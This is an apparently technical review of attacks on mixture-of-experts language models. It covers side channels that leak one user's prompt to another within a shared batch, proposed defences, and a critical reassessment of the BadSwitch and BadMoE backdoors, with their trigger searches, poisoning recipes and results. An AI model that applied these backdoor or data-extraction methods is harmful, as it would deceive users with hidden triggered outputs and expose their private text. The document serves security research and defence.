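Under expert-choice routing, any subset of the experts may select a token. With N experts there are 2^N subsets per layer, and with D layers there are 2^(DN) possible paths. The numbers grow very quickly:

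- Two layers of eight experts, as in the experiment, give 2^16 paths, or 65,536.
- All 32 layers of Mixtral give 2^256 paths, about 10^77, far more than any computer could try.
- Two layers of 64 experts, a common number in newer models, already give 2^128.

The attacker would have to repeat this search for every guess, so the total local work grows as 2^(DN) × VM².

Even in the small experiment, Yona and colleagues limited the search. They estimated the path first and considered only the 2,517 paths that differed from the estimate in at most four of the 16 token-expert assignments. They also skipped the search when the outputs of the two runs were nearly the same, since a correct guess should change the output. For the full Mixtral, the same four-assignment limit would leave about 178 million paths per guess. Searching that many is possible, but the initial estimate would have to be right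 for at least 252 of the 256 assignments. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that their limit does not solve the general problem of adding layers.

The number of queries to the target model is a separate obstacle, which a faster local search would not reduce. For a prompt of M = 100 tokens and a vocabulary of V = 32,000 tokens, VM² is 320 million guesses, or 640 million queries. The victim's text would have to be in the batch for every query, but an ordinary user sends a prompt once. Even checking a single guess takes two queries, with the victim's text and the probe in a different order in each.

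Yona and colleagues call the attack "infeasible at present" against real systems and describe the capabilities they give the attacker as unrealistic.

### Shortcuts that might reduce the cost

They expect that better methods could make the attack much more efficient. One idea is to target the last MoE layer instead of the first, because no later attention step would mix the tokens and the attacker might not need to search for paths. But the guessed token and the victim's token would need to have the same vector at that layer, so every earlier layer would have to treat them identically. This could be hard to arrange in a deep model with a crowded batch. Another idea is to replace the exhaustive search with a system trained to predict the path from the output.

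Other shortcuts would reduce the number of queries to the target. A binary search might find the right position among 100 in about seven tests. The attacker might also learn something from tokens that do not tie, since knowing which of two tokens scored higher still rules out some guesses. By putting several probes in one batch, the attacker might be able to check a known candidate with a single query, so the victim would have to send the prompt only once.

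The attacker could also use a language model to suggest likely next tokens instead of trying the vocabulary in order. Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Quantamination* to attack a different weakness. On encyclopedia text, they needed an average of 985 guesses per token with one small general-purpose model and 1,343 with another, compared with about 25,000 for random guessing.

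If the tie-breaking attack could use both language-model guesses and binary search, recovering a 100-token prompt might take about 1,000 × 7 × 100 = 700,000 guesses instead of 320 million. The victim's text would still have to reappear more than a million times.

Yona and colleagues also believe the attack could work without white-box access. They use the local copy only to find blocking sequences and to identify paths, and an attacker could in principle do both by querying the service, though inefficiently.

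### Defences

The main proposed defence is to keep users' data independent within a batch, so that one user's text doesn't affect how another's is routed. This removes the leak entirely. Ordinary top-k routing without a capacity limit already has this property.

Developers can also train a model with expert-choice routing and avoid it when the model is in use. Sun and colleagues give each expert a fixed threshold, estimated during training, and the expert accepts any token that scores above it, regardless of the other tokens. They also trained models with expert-choice routing on large batches, then switched to thresholds for evaluation without retraining. The largest-batch version had a validation loss of 2.843, almost the same as the 2.844 of a model trained mainly with thresholds. Their training included a capacity limit to save memory, and a similar limit in a live service could bring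 back competition between users.

The other proposal is to add randomness to the capacity, the order of the batch, the input or the routing, which Yona and colleagues did not test. If the service only shuffled the batch, a correct guess would still make the probe's output switch between two values as the order changed, and an attacker who could resend the batch many times might notice. A random capacity would probably work better, because the last place would often not fall at the tied tokens, and the attacker would need many more runs to get a useful comparison.

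Developers have another reason to avoid expert-choice routing in language models. During training, later tokens in a text influence which experts process earlier ones, so the routing gives the model hints about the words it is supposed to predict. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, a paper from DeepSeek, calculated how much information the routing can carry. With N experts, an average of K per token and R = K/N, it is more than

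K log₂((1 − R) / R)

bits per token in each layer. For 16 experts and an average of two per token, this is 5.6 bits, or about 50 bits over nine layers. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of 32,000 takes only 15.

They also found signs of this leak in training. When they made experts choose from groups of 512 tokens instead of 8,192, the model's loss fell abnormally, by about 10%, and shuffling tokens between groups reduced the effect. They consider the flaw fatal because a model that learns to use the leaked information generalizes poorly. Language-model developers therefore already had good reason not to build the models most exposed to the tie-breaking attack.

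### Later attacks that steal data within a batch

Researchers have since found other ways to steal data from a shared batch. Some remove assumptions that Yona and colleagues made, but each requires other conditions, and none makes the tie-breaking attack practical.

Küchler and colleagues alter a model's architecture so that it copies data between users. Their attacks require a tampered model, but they do not require the victim's text to appear repeatedly or the attacker to search for paths. The alteration is small. In one model with more than 4,000 operations, the two copying attacks together added 19 operations and 8 kilobytes to a 5.7-gigabyte file. Copying cannot reveal the victim's prompt, because the model has already processed it by the time the backdoor activates. Only the less reliable variant, which makes the model repeat the prompt, can reveal it.

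The attack by Foerster and colleagues exploits dynamic quantization, the form of number compression that caused the accidental leaks Küchler and colleagues' checker found. It works without a router or an altered model. An 8-bit format has 256 levels, and the software spaces them to cover the range of the numbers it is compressing. In some settings, that range covers the whole batch. Suppose the attacker's numbers run from −1 to 1 and one of them is 0.5. If the victim's numbers fit within the same range, the software stores 0.5 as about 0.502. If they run from −3 to 3, the levels are further apart and the software stores 0.5 as about 0.494. The attacker's output therefore depends slightly on the victim's data.

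Foerster and colleagues used this to recover text one token at a time. The attacker records the probability the model gives its top choice of next token, then tries candidate tokens in place of the victim's until one reproduces that probability to within a millionth. With an open model, the attacker can test the candidates on their own copy, so the victim's text needs to pass through the service only once. This removes the tie-breaking attack's least realistic assumption. The method also works while the model is generating its answers, so in practice it would reveal the victim's answer more readily than the prompt.

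In tests with two texts per batch, the attack recovered 99.6 to 100% of tokens in the sequences it finished within four hours. It finished 96 and 88 of 100 sequences on the two general-purpose models. On a model trained only on children's stories, it finished all 100 sequences from such stories but only 12 from an encyclopedia. All three models were tiny by current standards, with between 1 million and 135 million parameters.

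With a larger batch, the attacker would have to fill every place except the victim's with copies of one text, which again means controlling who shares the batch. Noise is another difficulty. When Foerster and colleagues sent the same prompt to a commercial service 20 times with random word choice turned off, the probabilities varied between runs. They did not try the attack on a live service.

The weakness also depends on the software settings. Giving each token its own range closes the leak, and many serving programs already do this. Foerster and colleagues list one default mode of the serving program vLLM as vulnerable, but according to vLLM's documentation, that mode gives each token its own scale in the model's linear layers on some GPUs.

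Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found a stronger signal in a faster method of matrix multiplication. The method adds numbers from different tokens, multiplies the sums, and then cancels the unwanted parts. At low precision, rounding makes the cancellation incomplete, so traces of one request remain in another's output. They placed two requests in one pass through a model with 14 billion parameters and recorded the probabilities of the first request's five most likely next tokens. In at least 99.4% of cases, those probabilities were enough to identify which of 32 candidate texts the second request contained, even with their logarithms rounded to two decimal places. The signal is therefore much coarser than the one Foerster and colleagues relied on and might survive more noise.

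Like the oracle attack, this test picks out a known candidate rather than extracting unknown text. It also requires software that uses the faster multiplication. The standard low-precision mode of the serving program SGLang showed no such dependence between requests.

Routing could also leak information again, even in models that don't use expert choice. *Route Experts by Sequence, not by Token* (2025) warns that choosing experts across different users' inputs risks revealing information, and recommends choosing them within each text instead. *Sensitivity Inflation from Cross-Record Precision Routing in Private Quantized Fine-Tuning* (2026), a study of training on confidential data, lists MoE layers with capacity limits as a possible channel between records in a batch.

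A similar attack might work on the speed-up by Oncescu and colleagues, in which tokens borrow experts that the batch has already loaded. An attacker's token could borrow a particular expert only if another token had already caused the software to load it, so the attacker's output might reveal which experts the victim's tokens used. If the model sends a given token to nearly the same experts regardless of context, that would narrow down what the victim wrote. With many users in the batch, however, the attacker would learn only the combined set of loaded experts and could not easily tell whose tokens had used which.

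## Backdoor experiments that restrict triggered inputs to chosen experts

*Who Speaks for the Trigger?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) introduces BadSwitch, a backdoor for MoE models. Some experts respond more strongly to a trigger than others, and BadSwitch restricts triggered inputs to those experts. They should then learn the attacker's answer while the rest of the model continues to handle ordinary text. Like other backdoor attacks, BadSwitch does not depend on which other inputs are in the batch.

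The attacker in this design has the training data, can fine-tune the model, and can read its gradients. Zhao and colleagues imagine a company that runs an AI assistant for writing reviews and secretly sells "reputation management" to clients. The assistant behaves normally unless a hidden trigger makes it write an unduly positive or negative review. Unlike a supply-chain attacker, this company controls the serving code as well as the weights.

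### How BadSwitch works

The first stage is poisoned training, which the paper calls pretraining although it starts from an already trained model. The attacker mixes clean examples with poisoned ones that contain a temporary trigger and the attacker's chosen output. One such trigger replaces the Latin letter "o" with the identical-looking Cyrillic letter. The training program appends a learnable vector to every poisoned example and trains it along with the model's parameters. It also records each expert's gradients separately for clean and triggered examples and averages them over the training steps.

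The attacker then gives each expert a sensitivity score:

SenScore = ‖gₜ − g꜀‖ + α‖gₜ‖ / (‖g꜀‖ + ε)

Here gₜ and g꜀ are the expert's average gradients on triggered and clean examples, and the bars denote the length of a vector. The weight α is 0.5 in the main experiments, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The first term is large when the two gradients point in different directions, and the second is large when the triggered gradient is longer than the clean one.

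Real gradients have millions of components, but this example uses two. Suppose one expert has g꜀ = (1, 0) and gₜ = (0, 3). The difference has length 3.16 and the ratio of the lengths is 3, so the score is 3.16 + 0.5 × 3 = 4.66. A second expert with g꜀ = (1, 0) and gₜ = (1.2, 0) scores 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.8. In each layer, the attacker keeps the S experts with the highest scores.

An attacker can't type the learned vector into a prompt, so the next stage converts it into words. The attacker finds the vocabulary tokens whose vectors are closest to it in direction, three of them in the main experiments, and inserts them at random places in the poisoned examples. One poisoned film review in the paper contains the inserted words "adjective", "hospitality" and "BAC".

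Finally, the attacker retrains the model under two routing rules. The router picks the top k from all the experts for a clean example, but only from the sensitive experts for a triggered one. For example, a layer might have four experts with raw scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, of which the third and fourth are sensitive. If k = 2, a clean token with these scores goes to the first and second experts, and a triggered token with the same scores goes to the third and fourth. The sensitive experts therefore learn the attacker's output, and the others receive no triggered tokens at this stage.

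The training program imposes this restriction using labels that mark which examples are poisoned. A deployed model receives no such labels. Zhao and colleagues write that an input takes the restricted route if "a trigger is detected", but they do not specify a detector. Their training objective rewards only the right output text and has no term that would train the router to select the sensitive experts by itself.

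### Results on three models

The experiments used three open models:

- Switch Transformer, with eight experts per block, uses one per token. Triggered inputs could use three of the eight.
- QwenMoE chooses four of 60 experts, and triggered inputs could use 12.
- DeepSeekMoE chooses six of 64, and triggered inputs could use 18.

The last two also have shared experts, which the restriction does not affect.

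The poisoning ratio was 50%, which an attacker could reach only by running the training, not by slipping a few examples into another developer's data. Depending on the dataset, the backdoor made the model label film reviews as positive (SST-2), label news as world news (AG News), put an insult before web text (C4), or refuse to answer questions (ELI5). The figures below are percentages.

| Model | Task | ASR | Clean accuracy with the backdoor | Clean accuracy of the unpoisoned model |
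|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch Transformer | SST-2 | 90.4 | 86.8 | 86.3 |
| Switch Transformer | AG News | 99.5 | 91.5 | 88.3 |
| Switch Transformer | ELI5 | 80.0 | 100.0 | 89.5 |
| QwenMoE | SST-2 | 98.9 | 93.6 | 95.0 |
| QwenMoE | AG News | 100.0 | 75.0 | 88.9 |
| QwenMoE | ELI5 | 100.0 | 59.4 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeekMoE | SST-2 | 100.0 | 94.6 | 71.7 |
| DeepSeekMoE | AG News | 100.0 | 54.2 | 63.6 |
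| DeepSeekMoE | ELI5 | 73.1 | 66.7 | 100.0 |

On C4, the attack success rate was 96.4% for Switch Transformer, 83.2% for DeepSeekMoE and 52.9% for QwenMoE. Across all tests, it ranged from 90 to 100% on classification and from 53 to 100% on generation.

Clean accuracy fell by about 14 percentage points for QwenMoE on AG News and by a third or more for the two larger models on ELI5, and a user might notice drops this large. Zhao and colleagues do not define what counts as accurate for generated text, and an accuracy of 100% on open-ended questions is unlikely to mean that every answer was right.

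The comparison models also look weak. Poisoning appears to improve DeepSeekMoE's accuracy on film reviews by 23 points, probably because the unpoisoned version was poorly trained. *BadMoE* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2025), which presents a rival backdoor that leaves the router unchanged, reports 97.8% accuracy for the same model fine-tuned on clean reviews.

The same problem affects the paper's comparison with simpler attacks. BadNets, an older method, inserts a fixed phrase into the poisoned examples. On DeepSeekMoE and film reviews, Zhao and colleagues found that BadNets had an ASR of 98.9% but a clean accuracy of only 48.5%, no better than guessing. Wang, Pang and colleagues poisoned 1% of the examples instead of 50% and obtained an ASR of 99.3% with a clean accuracy of 97.0%. The two groups' training also differed in other ways, but BadSwitch's apparent advantage in clean accuracy may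 come largely from a setting where simple poisoning does badly.

On Switch Transformer, Zhao and colleagues also tested a subtler backdoor that changed facts in news summaries, for example by replacing "America" with "Germany". This is closer to the review-writing scenario than a fixed insult is. The backdoor worked on 60.0% of triggered inputs, which made it much less reliable than the classification backdoors.

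### Whether the restriction does the work

Half the training examples carried the trigger, and ordinary poisoning also works, so the high success rates may not be due to the routing. The paper tests this with ablations, which change one part of the method at a time, using Switch Transformer and film reviews.

| Experts that triggered inputs may use | Clean accuracy (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The 1 most sensitive | 55.9 | 72.7 |
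| The 2 most sensitive | 50.1 | 100.0 |
| The 3 most sensitive (the chosen setting) | 86.8 | 90.4 |
| The 5 most sensitive | 53.5 | 70.1 |
| All 8 | 88.9 | 87.0 |
| A random set | 81.5 | 53.4 |
| Another random set | 82.5 | 42.0 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude from the random sets that selecting experts by their gradients is crucial. The comparison suggests that the choice of experts matters if an attacker restricts them, but the backdoor worked almost as well with all eight allowed. The gap of 3.4 points is roughly 13 of the 400 or so triggered test reviews, and the unrestricted model was slightly more accurate on clean text. The simplest reading is that restricting the experts harms the backdoor if they are badly chosen and otherwise makes little difference.

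Clean accuracy is high with three experts, collapses with five, and recovers with eight. This variation looks more like noise between training runs than an effect of the number of experts.

The paper's figures for one setting show how large that noise is. For a 50% poisoning ratio, the main results give an ASR of 90.4%, but a table comparing poisoning ratios gives 69.9%. According to the appendix, both come from one training run, the 90.4% after one pass through the data and the 69.9% after five. The main text also pairs the 90.4% with a clean accuracy of 89.9%, which the model reached only after the eighth pass. From the second pass to the tenth, the ASR stayed between 69.9% and 85.7%, below the unrestricted model's 87.0%. After the fourth pass, the restricted model's clean accuracy was 88.9%, the same as the unrestricted model's, and its ASR was 75.8%. The paper does not give the number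 of passes behind the unrestricted result, so that result may also come from a favourable pass. Even so, the comparison shows no advantage from the restriction.

Results vary just as much across other settings. The ASR was 64.9% with 1% of examples poisoned, 87.8% with 10%, and 47.6% with 20%. Two fixed trigger phrases did worse than the learned one. One gave an ASR of only 21.3%, while the other reached 100% but cut clean accuracy to 49.9%. Two phrases are too few to show that the trigger must be learned.

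An experiment in *Routing-Mediated Structural Pseudo-Alignment in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) gives better evidence that routing can carry a backdoor. Only OLMoE's router was trained on poisoned data, while the experts were frozen. The model then gave the target output on about 99.8% of triggered inputs. Disabling the one expert in each layer that the trigger favoured cut this to about 23%, while disabling comparable experts had little effect.

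### The retest under ordinary inference

In a November 2026 revision of *BadMoE*, Wang, Pang and colleagues tested BadSwitch without telling the model which inputs carried the trigger and without overriding its router. They followed the original recipe as closely as they could, with a 50% poisoning ratio, a three-token learned trigger and three times as many sensitive experts as each token uses. They trained Mixtral, OLMoE and DeepSeekMoE on six tasks, three times each.

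The average ASR ranged from 0.0 to 15.7%. On DeepSeekMoE, which both groups tested, it was 9.3% for film reviews and 1.1% for news topics. Zhao and colleagues had reported 100% for both. The backdoor's true effect is smaller than the ASR, because a model without a backdoor would also give some inputs the attacker's target label by mistake. Wang, Pang and colleagues counted only inputs whose correct label differed from that target. The highest figure, 15.7%, came from OLMoE on a four-way emotion task in which it also mislabelled 16% of clean inputs. The models therefore behaved much like models with no backdoor.

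Wang, Pang and colleagues attribute the failure to the router, which does not reliably send triggered inputs to the experts that learned the attacker's answer. This explanation fits the method, because in the four-expert example a triggered token would go to the first and second experts once the restriction was gone, although only the third and fourth had learned from triggered tokens.

Their results do not establish that explanation, however. The researchers did not report how many triggered tokens reached the sensitive experts, or how the same models behaved with the restriction switched on. Mixtral also fits the explanation poorly. Its sensitive set held six of eight experts, so a router unaffected by the trigger that spread tokens evenly would still make three quarters of its choices within the set, compared with 28% in DeepSeekMoE. Yet the ASR was lower on Mixtral in five of the six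 tasks. Routing to a few wrong experts across 32 layers may be enough to break the backdoor, or the adapted training may never have planted a strong one. The retest also comes from researchers with a competing attack.

The same revision casts doubt on the claim that the learned triggers blend into the text. Adding them to film reviews raised average perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, from 847 to between 2,259 and 2,878. BadNets' fixed phrase raised it only to 1,446.

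### Downloaded models and operated services

The retest is a serious problem for a supply-chain attacker, because the victim's standard software applies the same top-k rule to every input and the attacker cannot add a second rule afterwards. The attacker could hide one in the model's list of operations, as Küchler and colleagues did for their batch attacks, but the victim would then have to accept a changed architecture as well as changed weights.

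Given the result with all eight experts, it would be easier for this attacker to drop the restriction. Training and use would then follow the same routing rule, and the method would become ordinary data poisoning with a learned trigger. An attacker who wants to control the route can train the router to send triggered tokens to chosen experts. *Trigger the Straggler* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) did this to slow down a service, and under ordinary inference 92.3 to 95.6% of the triggered tokens' expert assignments went to the chosen experts.

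The retest matters less for the review-writing company. It could search each prompt for the three trigger words and restrict the experts whenever those words appear, which would reproduce the conditions of training. But it could also rewrite the reviews directly. Zhao and colleagues did not examine whether changing the route would be easier to hide than rewriting the reviews.

They also suggest a legitimate use for triggers. A developer could plant one as a watermark and later query a suspected stolen copy to prove ownership. The thief would presumably run the model with ordinary routing, and if the retest is right, the watermark would then usually fail to appear.

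## Backdoor experiments that leave the router unchanged

BadSwitch trains with a second routing rule that ordinary serving software does not apply. BadMoE avoids this problem by working with the router as it is. Wang, Pang and colleagues, who published the attack in April 2025 and rewrote the paper substantially in November 2026, search for a short trigger that the existing router tends to send to certain experts. They then retrain those experts to help produce the attacker's answer. The victim runs the model with its normal routing rule, and the backdoor still works. (Zhang and colleagues describe BadMoE as poisoning the router too, but it leaves the router's weights alone.)

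The experiments leave little doubt that an attacker can plant such a backdoor. It is less clear whether the routing contributes much to its success, because simpler backdoors often work as well on the same models.

### The attacker's position

BadMoE assumes a supply-chain attacker with white-box access to an open model. The attack targets one task, so the attacker must know roughly what the victim will use the model for and have example data for that task. For instance, the attacker might fine-tune Mixtral to sort news articles by topic and publish the result. The model sorts ordinary articles well, which gives people a reason to download it, but when an article contains the trigger, the model labels it as sports.

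After publication, someone only has to get the trigger into a text that the model will read.

### Finding experts the task rarely uses

The attacker first runs clean examples of the task through the model (800 in the 2025 experiments) and counts how often the router selects each expert in one chosen layer. An expert's usage score is the share of tokens it processes. Suppose a layer has four experts, and over three tokens the router never selects the first expert, but selects the second three times, the third twice and the fourth once. An attacker who wants two target experts chooses the first and the fourth, the two least used.

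The attack retrains experts that the task hardly uses because this should do little harm to the model's performance on clean inputs.

In 2025, Wang, Pang and colleagues attacked two experts in one middle layer of each model (layer 12 in Mixtral and DeepSeekMoE, layer 6 in OLMoE). Two experts are 0.8% of Mixtral's 256 experts and about 0.2% of OLMoE's 1,024.

The paper's original title included the phrase "infecting dormant experts". The revised title uses "task-underutilized" instead, which is more accurate because an expert that rarely handles film reviews may be used often for something else. The revised tests found that the infected experts were heavily used on another task, so the backdoor does not sit in an unused part of the model.

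### Searching for the trigger

Next, the attacker looks for words that the router will send to the target experts. The search minimizes a loss that is low when the router gives those experts high probabilities:

L = −(1/n) Σₖ Σᵢ log pₖ,ᵢ

Here n is the number of tokens in the trigger, and pₖ,ᵢ is the probability the router gives target expert i for trigger token k. If the router gives the two target experts probabilities of 0.05 and 0.10 for a token, that token adds 3.0 + 2.3 = 5.3 to the sum. If it gives each of them 0.40, the token adds 1.8.

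Trying every pair of tokens would take about a billion tests with Mixtral's vocabulary of 32,000. The attacker instead uses a method that other researchers developed for finding text that makes chatbots ignore their safety training:

1. Start with a placeholder trigger of two exclamation marks.
2. Use the gradients to list 256 promising replacements for each token.
3. Build 250 variants of the trigger by swapping in random replacements from those lists, and test each variant on the model.
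4. Keep the variant with the lowest loss and return to step 2.

The 2025 experiments ran 256 rounds, or 64,000 tests, on a single graphics card with 80 gigabytes of memory. The attacker picks one of the triggers kept during these rounds, looking for a low loss and a perplexity close to that of ordinary text for the task, so that the trigger looks less out of place.

This search works because the router is a linear function of a token's vector. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) shows that tokens with similar vectors must therefore receive similar router scores, and confirms this on five models. The attacker needs tokens whose vectors score highly for the target experts.

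A token's vector also depends on the surrounding text, so the router might send the same trigger to different experts in another sentence. In 2025, Wang, Pang and colleagues argued that it would not, citing Xue and colleagues' finding that a router sends a given token to the same experts whatever the context. They also inserted their trigger at random places in film reviews and found that OLMoE's router consistently selected the two target experts, numbers 29 and 43.

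Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick dispute the general argument. In gpt-oss-20b, they compared the experts that process the word "apple" in everyday text and in text about programming. The two sets overlapped heavily in the first layer and less in later ones. Wang and colleagues think the fixed routing in Xue's models resulted from too little training. The test on OLMoE shows that a stable trigger exists for that model and task, but an attacker cannot assume that every newer model has one, especially for a later layer.

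### Training the backdoor

In the last stage, the attacker inserts the trigger into 1% of the training examples and replaces their answers with a chosen output. The rest keep their correct answers. The attacker then trains the model on all the examples, updating only the target experts and the attention modules while the router and all other experts stay frozen.

The 2025 experiments fine-tuned the attention modules with LoRA, which trains small additional matrices instead of the full weights. Attention determines the vectors that reach the routers, so retraining it can change which experts receive a token even though the routers stay the same. Retraining attention also lets the attacker store part of the backdoor outside the two experts that give the method its name.

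### A limit on what the target experts can do

In the first version of their paper, Wang, Pang and colleagues said they had rigorously proved that a few "dominating experts" can determine the output of a whole MoE layer. Their argument assumed that the numbers inside the model follow a bell-shaped distribution, which they checked by plotting 20 components of the model's vectors for one Wikipedia document.

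The revised theory is more modest. It separates the layer's output into the part from the target experts and the part from the others, and arrives at the bound

‖Δh‖ ≤ Γ · m_tgt

where Δh is the shift in the layer's output, m_tgt is the total weight that the router gives to the target experts, and Γ limits how far those experts can move the output per unit of weight.

The reasoning is easiest to follow for a single token whose vector and routing stay fixed while the attacker retrains the target experts:

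1. The layer's output is the weighted sum of the experts' outputs, Σᵢ gᵢeᵢ. Retraining changes the output of each target expert by some vector dᵢ and leaves the others alone.
2. The total change is therefore Δh = Σ gᵢdᵢ, summed over the target experts only.
3. The length of a sum of vectors is at most the sum of their lengths, so ‖Δh‖ ≤ Σ gᵢ‖dᵢ‖.
4. If no dᵢ is longer than Γ, this is at most Γ Σ gᵢ, and the sum of the target experts' weights is m_tgt.

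If the router gives the target experts a total weight of 0.05 and Γ is 40, the output can shift by at most 2. A weight of 0.5 and a Γ of 4 give the same limit. So an attacker can raise the limit by routing more of the trigger to the target experts or by training those experts to respond more strongly.

The bound proves that a retrained expert has no effect on a token that the router never sends to it, since m_tgt is then zero. But it only limits how large the shift can be, so the shift may be small even when m_tgt is large. Even a large shift may not produce the attacker's answer, because later layers may cancel or redirect it. The derivation also leaves out the changes to attention. The bound therefore gives a reason to steer the trigger towards the target experts, but it cannot show that the backdoor succeeds because of the steering.

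### Results on three models

The revised experiments use Mixtral, OLMoE and DeepSeekMoE with a poisoning ratio of 1%, compared with 50% in BadSwitch. The tasks are sentiment, topic and emotion classification, steering the sentiment of generated text, and making the model refuse requests. Wang, Pang and colleagues train each backdoor three times with different random seeds.

The weak result is emotion classification of Twitter posts on Mixtral, where the attack success rate was 61.6 ± 18.4%. With this spread, the backdoor may work on most posts in one run and on fewer than half in another. The first version had reported 91.6% for this model and dataset. One likely reason for the instability is the small number of poisoned examples. The Twitter dataset had 3,257 training posts in the first version, so poisoning 1% of them gives only about 33 examples.

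An unstable method is less of a problem for an attacker than for a researcher, because the attacker can use extra computation to train several copies, test them and publish the best one.

The first version compared BadMoE with four ordinary text backdoors. BadNets and two related methods, RIPPLe and LWP, use a rare word such as "tq" as the trigger, and InSent uses a fixed sentence about watching a 3D film. The table gives the highest attack success rate among the four, then BadMoE's, in percent.

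| Task and attacker's goal | Mixtral | OLMoE | DeepSeekMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (SST-2): "positive" | 100.0 / 100.0 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 100.0 / 100.0 |
| News (AG News): "sports" | 98.8 / 100.0 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 97.3 / 99.5 |
| Long film reviews (IMDB): "positive" | 65.6 / 98.4 | 53.1 / 100.0 | 56.0 / 99.9 |
| Twitter posts: "anger" | 54.1 / 91.6 | 77.3 / 99.6 | 99.2 / 100.0 |
| Dialogue summaries (SAMSum): refusal | 0.3 / 85.5 | 1.3 / 99.4 | 3.3 / 88.5 |
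| Questions about a passage (SQuAD): refusal | 75.3 / 74.4 | 93.3 / 99.5 | 95.4 / 99.5 |

BadMoE looks far better on some tasks and no better on others. In the classification tests, most of the ordinary attacks scored close to 50% on the long film reviews, and LWP scored almost exactly 25% on the four-way news task on all three models. A model that ignored the trigger and classified everything correctly would be expected to get these scores if the test included texts that already belonged to the attacker's chosen class. If it did, the ordinary attacks on long reviews mostly failed outright, and the high scores elsewhere include some inputs that needed no attack.

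Clean accuracy was similar for all the methods. On AG News, the backdoored Mixtral scored 92.4%, compared with 91.3% for Mixtral fine-tuned normally on clean data. A victim who tested the model on its advertised task would therefore have no reason to suspect a backdoor.

Performance on other tasks suffered more. After Wang, Pang and colleagues planted a backdoor for short film reviews, Mixtral's accuracy at sorting Amazon products fell from 82.8% to 77.5%, and OLMoE's from 66.0% to 55.7%. BadNets cut OLMoE's accuracy further, to 41.7%, but LWP did about as much damage as BadMoE. These comparisons are with the original models, and fine-tuning on clean reviews might also have harmed product sorting, so the backdoor may not be responsible for the whole loss.

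### Whether routing adds anything

The 2025 comparison was uneven because the ordinary attacks changed only the attention modules, while BadMoE also changed two experts. BadMoE therefore had both a different trigger and more parameters in which to store the backdoor. In the revised main comparison, the fixed-trigger attacks tune the same selected experts as BadMoE and differ only in the trigger. They often score as high as BadMoE. For example, BadNets scored 99.3% on DeepSeekMoE with film reviews.

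Another revised experiment, on Mixtral, varies both the trigger and the choice of experts. The full method, with an optimized trigger and a few selected experts, reached an attack success rate of 97.8%. A fixed trigger with all the experts tuned reached 98.0%. At least in this test, an attacker could have skipped the first two stages of BadMoE without lowering the success rate.

This result weakens one of the original arguments for the method. In 2025, Wang, Pang and colleagues had also tuned every expert in one layer with the fixed trigger "tq". In their tests on Twitter posts, this either reduced clean accuracy, as on DeepSeekMoE, or failed to plant a reliable backdoor, as on Mixtral. They concluded that the link between trigger and experts was essential, but the later result shows that it is not always essential on Mixtral.

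The first version's ablations on AG News already pointed the same way:

| Method | Mixtral ASR (%) | OLMoE ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full BadMoE | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Two random experts, with a trigger optimized for them | 99.4 | 98.6 |
| The little-used experts, with the fixed trigger "tq" | 96.0 | 89.4 |

Choosing little-used experts instead of random ones made almost no difference to the attack's success rate. It kept clean accuracy slightly higher on OLMoE (93.0% against 92.1%) but no higher on Mixtral. Optimizing the trigger helped more than choosing little-used experts, but the fixed trigger still worked most of the time.

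The larger gap on OLMoE is plausible because a fixed trigger is less likely to reach the target experts by chance there than on Mixtral. Mixtral uses two of eight experts for each token. If routing were even and random, a token would reach at least one of two target experts 46% of the time, and at least one token of a two-token trigger would do so 71% of the time. OLMoE uses eight of 64 experts, which lowers these figures to 24% and 42%. Real routing is neither even nor random, and the attack deliberately targets unpopular experts, so these figures are a guide only to the direction of the effect. They suggest that steering the trigger matters more in models with many small experts, a design that is more common in newer models.

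The best evidence for the optimized trigger comes from dialogue summaries on OLMoE, where it succeeded on 99.4% of inputs. Wang, Pang and colleagues also tried "Descartes", "Embourgeoisement" and "Ineffable Intrinsic Epiphany" as triggers with the same training settings, and each succeeded on fewer than 1%. On news, the same three reached 85 to 99%. The dialogues average about 410 words, and a short trigger may be too small a part of that text for a model to learn it from 40 poisoned examples. A trigger that reliably reaches the experts being trained could overcome this.

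The effect is large, but it comes from one model and apparently one training run. The revised attack tests no longer include summarization, so they don't repeat the result over several seeds. Length alone can't explain the failures, since the question-answering passages are even longer and ordinary triggers worked well on them.

Wang, Pang and colleagues also found that the trigger raised the target experts' average gate probability by only 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points. By comparison, when Zhang and colleagues retrained Mixtral's router, their trigger raised the target experts' share of assignments from about 23% to 94.5%.

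The average covers every token in the prompt, so it can be small even if the trigger tokens shift strongly toward the target experts. If the trigger is two tokens in a 100-token prompt, a rise of 20 points on each raises the average by only 0.4 points, the same as a rise of 0.4 points on every token. The small average does rule out that the trigger diverts a large part of the text to the target experts.

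An attacker who cares only about the success rate therefore has little reason to prefer BadMoE for most of these tasks. BadNets doesn't need expert counts, a gradient search or knowledge of the router, and it also works on models without experts. Any advantage of BadMoE would have to be in harder cases, such as long dialogues, or in resisting attempts to remove the backdoor.

### Necessary but not sufficient

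The revised paper also intervenes directly on the target experts, which gives a clearer picture of their role than success rates can. Wang, Pang and colleagues ran three tests of 200 inputs each:

| What they changed | Inputs | Attacker's output |
|---|---|---|
| Restored the target experts' original weights | Triggered | 0 of 200 |
| Silenced the target experts | Triggered | 0 of 200 |
| Forced the routing to the target experts | Clean | 0 of 200 |

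The backdoor vanished in the first two tests, so it depends on the retrained experts. Restoring the weights is the more informative test because a restored expert still performs its original function, while silencing an expert removes everything it contributes and might disrupt the model in other ways. The attention modules kept their malicious training in both tests, but they were not enough to sustain the backdoor on their own.

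The backdoor needs the target experts, but the third test shows that sending text to them is not enough to produce the attacker's answer.

The training recipe may explain why the backdoor fails without the expert, yet forcing clean tokens through the expert does not activate it. The attacker trains on clean and poisoned examples together, and a little-used expert still processes some clean tokens. The expert therefore learns to respond in a particular way to the vectors that the trigger produces, while still treating ordinary vectors normally. A clean token forced through the expert does not supply the vectors that set off this response. The retrained attention probably matters too, since it has to carry the expert's response from the trigger to the last token of the prompt, where the model chooses its answer.

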